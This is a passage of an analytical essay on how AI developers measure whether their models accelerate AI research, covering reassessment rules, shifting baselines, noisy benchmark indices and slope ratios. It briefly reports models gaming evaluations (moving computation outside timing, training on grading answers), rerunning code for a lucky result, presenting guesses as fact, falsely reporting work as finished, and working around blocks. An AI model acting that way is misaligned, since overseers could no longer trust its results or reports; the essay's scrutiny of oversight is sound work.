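| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 = rule-out line |

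Mythos Preview passed every mark except the one for the compiler. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided evidence that a model fell short of its threshold, and it did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached it. A model that failed the tests lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research, but a model that passed might still be unable to do the rest of a researcher's job.

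A fixed test doesn't change over time as a job does, but models eventually score so far above the human baseline that comparing them with people no longer distinguishes between them. This happened with Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview sped up language-model training about three times as much as Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic kept reporting the scores to compare Mythos Preview with its earlier models.

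The human equivalents also depend on the software around the model. On the chip-programming task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, just under the mark for 8 hours of human work. With an experimental scaffold, its speedup was 427-fold, well above the mark for 40 hours. A developer that tests a model with last year's tools may underestimate it considerably.

Mythos Preview also found ways to cheat. In the training task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task it trained on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded the attempts it flagged and had people check the highest scores.

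The tests could no longer settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on experience of using the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, because the model does so well on any task clear enough to serve as a formal test.

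Anthropic published examples of failures instead. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on programming an AI chip and found repeated factual errors, even after twice asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, most of which reran identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an outlier as a new best result.

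These weaknesses are in checking and judgment, which become a larger part of the job as AI takes over the coding. But Anthropic found the examples by searching its internal reports of problems with Claude, and it published no matching sample of mistakes by junior researchers. The examples show that the model makes errors a good researcher should avoid, but not how often an entry-level researcher makes errors just as bad.

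In the system card, Anthropic also replied to the objection that METR would publish a month later. It thought a model was unlikely to speed up progress dramatically without being able to replace many of the company's senior researchers. It argued that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that narrow help would not be enough unless the model was extremely good at something central to the research. Anthropic expected such an ability to be obvious to its staff.

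This is a reasonable argument about a sudden, narrow breakthrough. It also explains how Anthropic could reach its verdict even though staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The argument is weaker for gradual change, because staff who get used to each new model will find it hard to notice how much AI has changed their work since 2024, and neither survey asked them to make that comparison.

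### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI first applied its current framework in April 2025, to o3 and o4-mini, and found that neither reached High for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July 2026 that none of the three GPT-5.6 models did either. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI judged in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level but that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, did not. Astra was the first model released outside the company to meet this level.

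OpenAI assessed the High level with a dedicated set of evaluations and reported some further assessments for information only. Evaluations of a model are indirect evidence for this threshold, because OpenAI defined it by the model's impact on its researchers compared with 2024. For example, OpenAI reached different verdicts on Astra and Sol, but it used both models internally, so its researchers' output reflected help from both. To rate each model, the company had to estimate what that model could contribute on its own.

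OpenAI has published one figure on how much its researchers use AI, though not as evidence for this verdict. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as reporting that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The figure would be 1 if every researcher had one human assistant working the same hours. OpenAI therefore had the equivalent of about three assistants per researcher, in quantity of work alone, three months before it released a model that it rated High.

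The two findings are compatible if an agent's workday is worth much less than an engineer's. The agents would match one assistant per researcher if each of their workdays were worth about a third of an engineer's (1 divided by 3.1). OpenAI's figure measures the agents' effort, not the usefulness of their results, so it cannot show whether their workdays were worth that much.

In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher that would choose its own questions. These are company goals, not safety thresholds, but OpenAI announced the equivalent of an intern about two months before the High verdict, its announcement of the equivalent of a mid-career engineer. People usually take years to make that step. The November verdict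 concerns a released model, so an internal model may have reached High earlier, and internal models are the ones that speed up OpenAI's research.

Under OpenAI's framework, reaching High for self-improvement requires stronger security controls but does not stop development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for acknowledging that Astra had reached this level and for increasing its monitoring, but doubts that the new measures would be enough when they mattered most.

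An outside test in the same month was less favourable to GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI gave it and five other models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none reached the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Epoch AI does not build frontier models, so its tasks differ from those of an OpenAI engineer. Its standard differs too, because a model that is fast, cheap and able to work on many tasks at once can help a researcher as much as a good assistant would, even if nobody would hire it to do the job alone.

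## Comparing a new model with the last one assessed

A developer can usually compare a new model with the one before it, even when it can't compare the model with an engineer from 2024. Google and Anthropic use the model-to-model comparison to decide when a new model needs a new assessment, and it suits that purpose well. How much it misses depends on which earlier model is the baseline and what the assessors measure.

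### The reassessment rules at Google and Anthropic

Google carries out a full assessment, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It fully assesses a later version of the same model only if that version shows a material gain over the last fully assessed checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and the gain could undermine Google's case for accepting the risk.

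Google looks for such a gain by comparing versions when it finishes a round of post-training. It considers where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It may run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to judge whether the gain affects the risk. Google introduced the idea of these checks in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

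The baseline in this rule stays in place until the next full assessment. If three consecutive updates each bring a small gain, Google compares the third with the checkpoint it last assessed in full, so the comparison covers all three gains. Google also treats two versions as the same model only if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A model from a new run gets a full assessment before release, even if it is barely better than the old one. Drift can build up only among versions that share an original run, although this protection weakens as developers get larger gains from post-training.

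Under Anthropic's rule, a public model needs a new analysis if it is "significantly more capable" than every model the company has already publicly analysed, so a weaker release in between does not lower the threshold. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

However, the baseline can rise quickly. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it explained that the comparison was with the models in its last Risk Report. By July, its policy also counted analyses in system cards, which it publishes with every release. A new model can now join the baseline on the day it comes out. If every system card counts as an analysis, the last assessed model may simply be the last one released.

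Neither company says how large a gain has to be. The words "significantly" and "material" leave that decision to the developer, whereas Anthropic's 2024 rule specified a fourfold increase in effective compute. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not specify when, or what information they would receive.

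One of Anthropic's triggers is based on how a model is used. Anthropic must include in its next Risk Report any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if the model is only slightly better than its predecessor.

Neither company defines the danger level by comparison with an earlier model. Google does count a version as materially better if it reaches a danger level that the previous version had not, but the level is the same for both versions, and the comparison only shows that the new version is over it and the previous one was not.

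### What the comparison does well

Full assessments take a lot of human work. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic's assessment of biological risk included expert testing and an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates spent 16 hours working alongside AI specialists. Independent experts then graded the results. In July, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5 in this field, and had run only automated chemical and biological tests on it.

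That shortcut depends on correctly judging which model is stronger. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on several of the automated tests. Anthropic concluded from additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this area. That may well be right, but the tests Anthropic skipped would have helped to settle the question.

Comparing two models on the same tests also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose two models each solve about half the tasks in a set of 100. If each model gets a different random set, the gap between their scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 7 percentage points. If both attempt the same 100 tasks and get different results on only 12, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, because both models get the same result on the other 88.

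If a test goes wrong, the developer can rerun it on the older model. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that a bug had limited models to a working memory of 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text), even if they could handle a million. It fixed the bug and retested Opus 4.6. Developers can't correct a mistake in a historical baseline this way, because they can't rerun the research of 2018 to 2024.

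Staff can also notice differences that a test misses. Anthropic's internal test CoBench gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they were on a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, but Anthropic's impression from using both was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to end its investigations sooner. People can make this sort of comparison fairly well when they have used both models within the past few weeks.

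### Seven releases at 12%

In this invented example, each release makes AI research 12% faster than the release before it. The company fully assesses any model that makes research at least 25% faster than the baseline model did. The danger level is twice the original research speed.

| Release | Research speed (start = 1) | Gain over previous release | Gain over last assessed model | Full assessment under the last-assessed rule? |
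|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 12% | 12% | No |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12% | 25% | Yes |
| 3 | 1.40 | 12% | 12% | No |
| 4 | 1.57 | 12% | 25% | Yes |
| 5 | 1.76 | 12% | 12% | No |
| 6 | 1.97 | 12% | 25% | Yes |
| 7 | 2.21 | 12% | 12% | No |
| 8 | 2.48 | 12% | 25% | Yes |

If the company compares each model with the previous release, it never carries out another full assessment, because the gain is always 12%, below the 25% that would trigger one. After 20 releases, research would be almost ten times as fast as at the start.

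If the company uses the last assessed model as its baseline, every second release triggers an assessment, because two 12% speedups compound to 25.4%. This is a great improvement, but it still misses the release that matters most, the seventh, which is the first to exceed twice the original speed. The seventh release is only 12% faster than the sixth, which the company has just assessed. The next full assessment comes at the eighth release, when research is about 2.5 times as fast as it was originally.

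The company can close this gap with an early warning. A model can be almost 25% faster than the last one assessed without triggering an assessment, so the warning should go off at 1.6 times the original speed (2 ÷ 1.25). The sixth release, at 1.97, is past that point. When assessing that release, the company would know that the next model could cross the danger level without triggering an assessment. It could then prepare stronger safeguards or commit to assessing the next model regardless.

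Google's alert thresholds serve this purpose, but Google may update a threshold after a model reaches it if Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the danger level is still distant. This makes sense if a test turned out to be too easy, but it can also reopen the gap. If the company in the example raised its warning level from 1.6 to 1.9, a model assessed at 1.85 would no longer reach it. The next model could then reach 2.3 without a full assessment.

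The release schedule also affects when a developer has to reassess. If the company in the example releases a model every two months, a competitor that makes the same progress but releases only once a year would see a single jump of 97% and would reassess immediately under either rule. A developer may release improvements as soon as they are ready for good commercial reasons, without trying to avoid scrutiny.

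Anthropic published at least seven system cards in under five months, between April 7 and September 1, 2026, for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Those models did not improve in seven even steps, and several were weaker than an earlier one, so the 12% is not an estimate of their actual progress. But a review that considers only the size of each step could miss a lot of progress in that time. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports guard against this if they measure the total change.

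### The last released model and the last assessed model

In June 2026, the choice of baseline greatly affected how large an advance Mythos 5 appeared to be. Anthropic was about to release the model, which it also offered to the public with extra safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's previous release was Opus 4.8, but the last model it had assessed directly against its acceleration threshold was Mythos Preview, because it had judged that neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 advanced the frontier of what its models could do. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

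Here the last release was the weaker model, and using it as the baseline would have made the improvement look too large. Developers sell models of several sizes, and a smaller one can follow a larger one. Three weeks later, for example, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5, its best model of that size, but it did not advance the company's overall frontier. A company that always compared a new model with its last release would get false alarms when that release was weak and false reassurance when it was strong.

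It is therefore better to compare a new model with the strongest one already assessed, but that model can be hard to identify because one model may be stronger at some things and weaker at others. In July, Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to the frontier set by Mythos 5, but Opus 5 scored slightly higher on Anthropic's capability index and did better on CoBench. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called Mythos 5 its previous frontier model in one place and Opus 5 its previous frontier in another. The two models are so close that the choice hardly affects the verdict, but a company tracking the total change has to know which model it is measuring from.

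Leaving out models that are never released is a bigger omission. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August Risk Report described an unreleased model with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work. A comparison between one public release and the next would miss this model, although Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports cover unreleased models if their risks significantly exceed those of earlier ones.

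According to Axios, Anthropic also reported that the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview earlier in the year. Comparing successive improvements can show whether they are getting bigger, but not how close the company is to a danger level. For example, if the first improvement made research 60% faster and the second made it another 30% faster, the second would be half as large, but together they would make research more than twice as fast (1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08).

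### When each assessment inherits the last verdict

If a new model is compared with the last one assessed, small gains across models add up only until the next assessment. What happens to them then depends on what the assessors measure.

In the 12% example, the second release triggers a full assessment. Suppose the assessors find that the model makes research 25% faster than the starting model did, decide that this does not overturn the earlier verdict, and make it the new baseline. At the fourth, sixth and eighth releases, they find another 25% gain over the latest baseline and reach the same conclusion. They are right every time that the model is only moderately better than the last one they assessed. But by the eighth release, research is 2.48 times as fast as at the start, and the assessors have done four full assessments without noticing that the speedup has passed the danger level.

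To prevent this, each full assessment has to measure the distance to the danger level from the original starting point. The comparison with the last model can determine when the assessment happens, but it shouldn't determine the result.

Anthropic combines the two. It publishes a Risk Report, and each new system card explains how the model changes that report's analysis. Its published verdicts on automated research in 2026 were as follows.

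| Month | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (Risk Report) | Far from fully automating research; risk "very low" |
| April | Mythos Preview | Below the threshold; picture not greatly different from February's, but confidence moderately lower |
| June | Mythos 5 | Below the threshold, on the same two grounds as Mythos Preview |
| July | Opus 5 | Below the threshold, on the same two grounds as Mythos 5 |
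| August | All models as of July 15 (Risk Report) | Risk "low"; confidence lower than in earlier reports |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Below the threshold, for the same two reasons as Mythos 5 |

Anthropic judged each model against the danger level itself, although the repeated wording suggests that each verdict relied on the one before. Its two grounds were that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and that it did not consider the model close to replacing its researchers. It also gathered new evidence for each model. For Mythos 5, this included a sample of 886 everyday uses within the company. In 41 of them the model presented an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in 9 it worked around a block instead of stopping.

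Those counts could have become a useful baseline if Anthropic had drawn a similar sample for each later model, because readers could have seen whether such mistakes were disappearing. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took fewer reckless actions and that its weaknesses were more modest than those of some earlier models, but it gave no counts to compare with June's. It had also stopped running the automated research tasks that had become too easy for its models. Anthropic therefore published less evidence in September for the same two grounds.

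Small losses of confidence can add up just as small gains in speed do. Suppose an assessor starts out 99% sure that a company is below the threshold, and each new model halves the odds of that. The assessor's confidence falls to 98%, then 96%, 93%, 86%, 76% and 61%. In the first few reports, the assessor could honestly claim to be only slightly less confident than before. But by the sixth model there would be about a 40% chance that the company had crossed the threshold, which calls for a very different response from a 1% chance. When Anthropic changed its assessment from "very low" to "low", readers could see that it had moved but not by how much, which a number would have shown.

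A series of comparisons also depends on the quality of the first assessment. Anthropic's series begins with its February report, whose argument METR found inadequate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not Mythos Preview. By the time METR published it in May, Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos Preview did not greatly change the February assessment. That comparison could be accurate without fixing the problems in the February analysis.

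METR made the two kinds of judgment separately when it tested Mythos 5.1. In findings that Anthropic published in September, METR concluded that the model was probably more capable than current public models. It also judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The second judgment is useful even to a reader who knows nothing about the earlier models.

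Fisheries scientists use the term "shifting baseline syndrome" for what happens when people let the baseline move without noticing. In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the marine biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts from the smaller stocks. The sea can therefore lose most of its fish even though no generation sees more than a moderate decline.

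At a fast-growing AI company, a new generation of staff may arrive every year. Someone who joined in 2026 has never done the job without AI agents, and may judge each new model by how much it improves on the agents they started with. Pauly recommended using old accounts and records to recover the earlier baseline. AI developers have an advantage because they can keep the old model and ask new staff to work with it for a day.

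### Small steps, noisy tests

Real measurements are less precise than the 12% in the example. Anthropic gives these scores on its capability index.

| Model | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

The steps between the models are about 1.3 points each, while the ranges are 9 to 11 points wide. If the errors were independent, two models would have to differ by about 7 points, or about six steps, before an assessor could be confident that one was better. The required gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the models took many of the same tests and some of the errors should cancel out. Anthropic would need to publish a range for the difference between two models to show how much smaller the required gap is.

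If the ranges overlap in a single comparison, an assessor may reasonably report no significant change. This means only that the test could not detect a change, and one may still have occurred. Six such reports in a row are compatible with a large total gain. If the next assessor takes each report as evidence that nothing changed, noise in the tests has the same effect as a generous threshold.

Minor changes to a test can reverse the ranking of two similar models. On one set of virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and was probably right, but a rule based on which model scored higher would have produced opposite results before and after the update.

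Errors also build up when an assessor multiplies successive comparisons. Suppose each comparison in the 12% example is accurate to within about 10% and the errors are independent. After seven comparisons, the uncertainty grows to about 29% (it increases with the square root of the number of comparisons). The estimate that research is 2.21 times as fast would have a range of about 1.7 to 2.8, so the assessor couldn't be sure that the speed of research had doubled. A single direct comparison with the starting model, also accurate to within 10%, would give a range of about 2.0 to 2.4.

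This happens only if evaluators measure the models again for each comparison, for example with different tasks. If they measure every model once on the same scale, the errors for the models in between cancel out, leaving only those for the first and last. Changing the tasks can also make it impossible to link the comparisons. On an early version of CoBench, Mythos 5 scored somewhat lower than Mythos Preview. On a later version with more problems, Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, so they can't be used to tell whether Mythos 5.1 is better at this work than Mythos Preview, which came out five months earlier.

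Errors that always go in the same direction are worse, because they don't average out. A test will understate each improvement if models are already close to its maximum score. Suppose it shows a gain of 9% whenever the true gain is 12%. After seven releases, the recorded speedup would be 1.83 times when the true speedup was 2.21 times, and the company would believe it was still below a twofold threshold.

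Statisticians who calculate inflation face a related problem called chain drift. They often compare prices with the previous month's and multiply the monthly changes together, because a fixed shopping basket goes out of date. But the result can differ from a direct comparison of the first and last months. For example, a shop sells coffee and tea for $1 a packet, and customers buy ten packets of each. The next month coffee is half price, and they buy 30 packets of coffee and five of tea. In the third month, coffee costs $1 again.

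Prices are back where they started, so there has been no inflation overall. But if statisticians weight each price change by what people bought in the earlier of the two months, the first month's basket falls from $20 to $15, a factor of 0.75, and the second month's basket rises from $20 to $35, a factor of 1.75. Multiplying the two factors gives measured inflation of 31% (0.75 × 1.75 = 1.3125).

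AI evaluators also change their basket of tests, dropping those that no longer distinguish between models and adding harder ones. One comparison may mostly reflect gains in coding, and the next may mostly reflect gains in long research tasks. Multiplying the two results gives a figure that doesn't measure progress in either ability and could be higher or lower than a direct comparison of the first and last models would show.

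Comparing every new model directly with the original baseline would be simpler, but it requires a test with an unusually wide range of difficulty, from tasks the old model can solve to tasks the new one fails. If the old model solves 3 tasks out of 100 and the new one solves 98, the test shows a large improvement, but not whether the new model speeds up research twofold or tenfold.

Anthropic's index puts many models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that have few tests in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is always set at 130. However, Anthropic recalculates the whole scale whenever it adds new results, so other older models' scores shift slightly. A developer that set its threshold at a particular score would have to recalculate the threshold as well.

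A practical compromise is to keep a few older models as reference points and retest them alongside the new model at each full assessment. In the 12% example, the company could compare the seventh release with the fourth, and the fourth with the starting model. Using two comparisons instead of seven would narrow the range for the total speedup from 1.7–2.8 to about 1.9–2.5, and neither comparison would have to span all seven releases. The company would have to maintain the older models and the software they ran on.

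## Measuring whether progress has sped up

Comparing a new model with an old one shows how much AI has improved. To tell whether the pace has changed, an assessor also needs a date for each model and a fair way to compare periods. Anthropic began publishing a measurement of this change in pace in April 2026. It plots its best models' scores on its capability index by date, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, and divides the recent slope by the earlier slope. This slope ratio is 2 if scores have recently risen twice as fast as before.

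### Turning benchmark scores into one number

Anthropic adapted its index from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Both versions are based on item response theory, which examiners use to estimate how able each candidate is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here each AI model is a candidate and each benchmark is a question. The formula is:

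predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a score between 0 and 100% along an S-shaped curve.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 2, a model with a capability of 1 should score 12%, one at 2.5 should score 73%, and one at 3.5 should score 95%.

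Software then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and α values that most closely reproduce all the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks. The missing scores are acceptable if there is enough overlap between models. For example, a 2023 model and a 2026 model may have no benchmarks in common, but a 2024 model that shares some with each can link them.

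The scale has no natural zero or unit, so its designers have to choose them. A model that scores 160 is therefore not twice as capable as one that scores 80. These choices don't affect the slope ratio, because moving the zero leaves both slopes unchanged and changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor. But the ratio does assume that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. This assumption has some support, because Ho and colleagues found that a rise of about 0.19 on their scale corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon for both weak and strong models.

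Anthropic fitted its version to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores, but they can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers or compare them directly with Epoch AI's public index.

### The April 2026 result

For the trend, Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring configuration and leaves out any model that did not advance the company's frontier. It then has to choose a breakpoint, the date at which the earlier line ends and the recent one begins. When it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic set the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn. The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the choice of breakpoint determined whether the measured speedup exceeded it. (Anthropic attributed the speedup to human research, so it did not count the result as crossing the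 threshold.)

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Recent slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all the difference between the ratios comes from the recent slopes. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. Over that short a period, a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the annual slope by about six points, more than a third of the earlier pace. The higher ratio is therefore very sensitive to small errors in that score.

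Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result depended on any of them. It also refitted the index as of each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check that the method didn't make every new model look like a break in the trend. Anthropic described the ratio as relatively stable when it removed benchmarks and models, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. These results are good evidence that the trend bent upwards, but not of how much it bent.

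Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, which is a problem because the S-shaped curve flattens near the top. On a benchmark with an α of 1, going from 95% to 98% implies a capability gain almost eight times as large as going from 50% to 53%. A few badly written questions can therefore shift a strong model's estimated capability considerably. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest very hard benchmarks, because few models have yet scored well on them.

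Anthropic produces its 95% ranges by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The ranges reflect how much the score depends on individual tests, but not errors that affect the whole collection, such as having too few tests of research judgment.

### How often the test raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their version of the method on simulated data, where they knew the true pace, and let the software choose the breakpoint. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if every model had sped up. But when the pace had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

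Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and uses a test that catches every real doubling but also has this 38% false alarm rate. After an alarm, the chance rises only to about 40% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend their method for flagging possible accelerations, which should then be checked against other evidence. Anthropic similarly treats a high ratio as a reason to investigate.

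Anthropic trusts a low ratio more than a high one. It reasons that if overall progress has not accelerated, AI is not accelerating it either, so a low ratio can rule out the danger. This reasoning holds only if the test would have detected an acceleration. In the simulations, raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long, so a developer with noisy scores could go most of a year without an alarm.

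### Why the breakpoint is a choice of baseline

The models before the breakpoint are the baseline. In April, the baseline's endpoint hardly mattered because Anthropic's earlier models had improved at a steady pace. The endpoint matters much more if the pace has been rising gradually.

Suppose that the pace of progress rises by 20% with each generation of models and that every generation lasts equally long. The table shows how fast progress appears when an assessor measures it against the original pace, against the average pace of all earlier generations, and against the pace of the previous generation.

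| Generation | Compared with the original pace | Compared with all earlier generations | Compared with the last generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.67 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 2.99 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 7 | 3.58 | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 2.08 | 1.20 |

If each generation of models makes progress 1.2 times as fast as the previous one did, the pace will have doubled from the original baseline by the fourth generation. An assessor who compares each generation only with the one before it will never find this doubling, because that ratio is always 1.2.

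The middle column shows the ratio when the breakpoint moves forward with each release and the earlier segment includes every model before the breakpoint. This is easy to do by accident, since using all the available history seems more rigorous than using part of it. But the ratio then doesn't reach 2 until the eighth generation, when progress is already more than four times its original speed.

A long recent segment also understates the speedup. If the assessor puts generations 0 and 1 in the earlier segment and generations 2 to 4 in the recent one, the average pace is 1.1 times the original before the breakpoint and 1.75 times after it. The ratio is 1.6, although the latest generation progresses at 2.07 times the original pace. A short recent segment would be more up to date but as noisy as the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Reporting several breakpoints, as Anthropic did,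 at least lets readers see the trade-off.

Freezing the earlier segment fixes which models are in it, but their scores can still change. Anthropic's regular recalculations lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.29 points in June to 159.46 in September, a fall equal to more than a month and a half of normal progress. If Anthropic compared September's scores with a line calculated in June, it would understate its progress by about that much. It therefore has to refit the line to the same old models each time it makes the comparison.

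The line that Anthropic now treats as its historical trend ends just before Mythos Preview, so newer releases don't affect it. But it starts with Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and progress may have sped up at about that time. Ho and colleagues ran their test on real models from many developers and found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, or 1.95 times as fast.

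If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, the company's "historical" trend already includes most of that speedup. Doubling the trend would then mean progressing almost four times as fast as before April 2024. That would be a much harder test than the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which required doubling the 2018–2024 pace.

### Distance from the old line

A simpler method is to measure how far a new model scores above the old trend line, extended to the model's release date. Dividing that gap by the line's slope converts it into time. In April, Anthropic fitted the line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found that it rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it.

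5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

If the old trend had continued, Anthropic would have reached the same score in September. This comparison is easier to understand than a ratio, and it doesn't require fitting a line to two or three recent models.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the trend line, less than a month ahead of it. Opus 4.8 was on the line too. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took the Opus 4.7 result as confirmation that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. On this view, the fairest comparison is between models of the same class, and the Opus models were improving no faster than before. But Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for only about seven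 weeks by then.

Anthropic described later models as being about as far above the old line as Mythos Preview. A rough estimate of each model's distance above the line is the original 5.8 points, plus the model's published gain over Mythos Preview, minus the rise in the line since April.

| Model (2026) | Points above the old line | Months ahead of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 5.8 | 5 |
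| Opus 4.7 (April) | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 to 6 | About 5 |
| Opus 5 (July) | About 5 to 6 | 4 to 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | About 5 | 4 to 5 |

Later models did not move further and further from the trend line, as they should have if Mythos Preview had been the start of an acceleration. Anthropic concluded in September that the evidence suggested a one-time jump, which had raised the whole trend line without making it steeper.

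A single jump can temporarily produce a high slope ratio. A jump worth five months of progress makes the average pace at least double over any period of up to five months that includes it. Over a full year, the company would make 17 months of progress, or 1.4 times the normal amount, and over two years the ratio would fall to about 1.2. The high ratios in April were therefore consistent with either a jump or a lasting acceleration, and only later releases could show which had occurred.

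The later releases weakly support Anthropic's interpretation. From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, the index rose by about 4.9 points in 21 weeks. It would have risen by about 5.5 points at the old pace and about 11 at double that pace. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the published ranges allow a true gain of anywhere from slightly below zero to 11 or 12 points. Some of the errors are probably shared, which would narrow the range, but these figures do not rule out that Anthropic's pace had doubled since April.

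The comparison between Opus models also became less reassuring in July. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend. The published scores imply that it scored 7 or 8 points higher than Opus 4.7 had about three months earlier, which is roughly two to two and a half times the old pace. This estimate uses only two models and a short period, so it is as fragile as April's higher ratio. Still, anyone who was convinced by the Opus comparison when it showed no acceleration should also take this result seriously.

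Anthropic did not think Opus 5 indicated a further acceleration, but called the evidence inconclusive. It also left the model out of the slope ratio. Opus 5 scored 162.1, the highest Anthropic had measured, but this was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3, so Anthropic did not treat Opus 5 as a new frontier model.

Several "one-time" jumps could add up to a lasting acceleration. If a jump as large as Mythos Preview's happened every five months, Anthropic would be progressing at twice its old pace, even if each jump had its own explanation and the models between jumps stayed on trend. An assessor who redrew the trend line after every jump would keep finding normal progress. Anthropic's charts still show the old line, so a second jump would put a model about ten months ahead of it instead of five.

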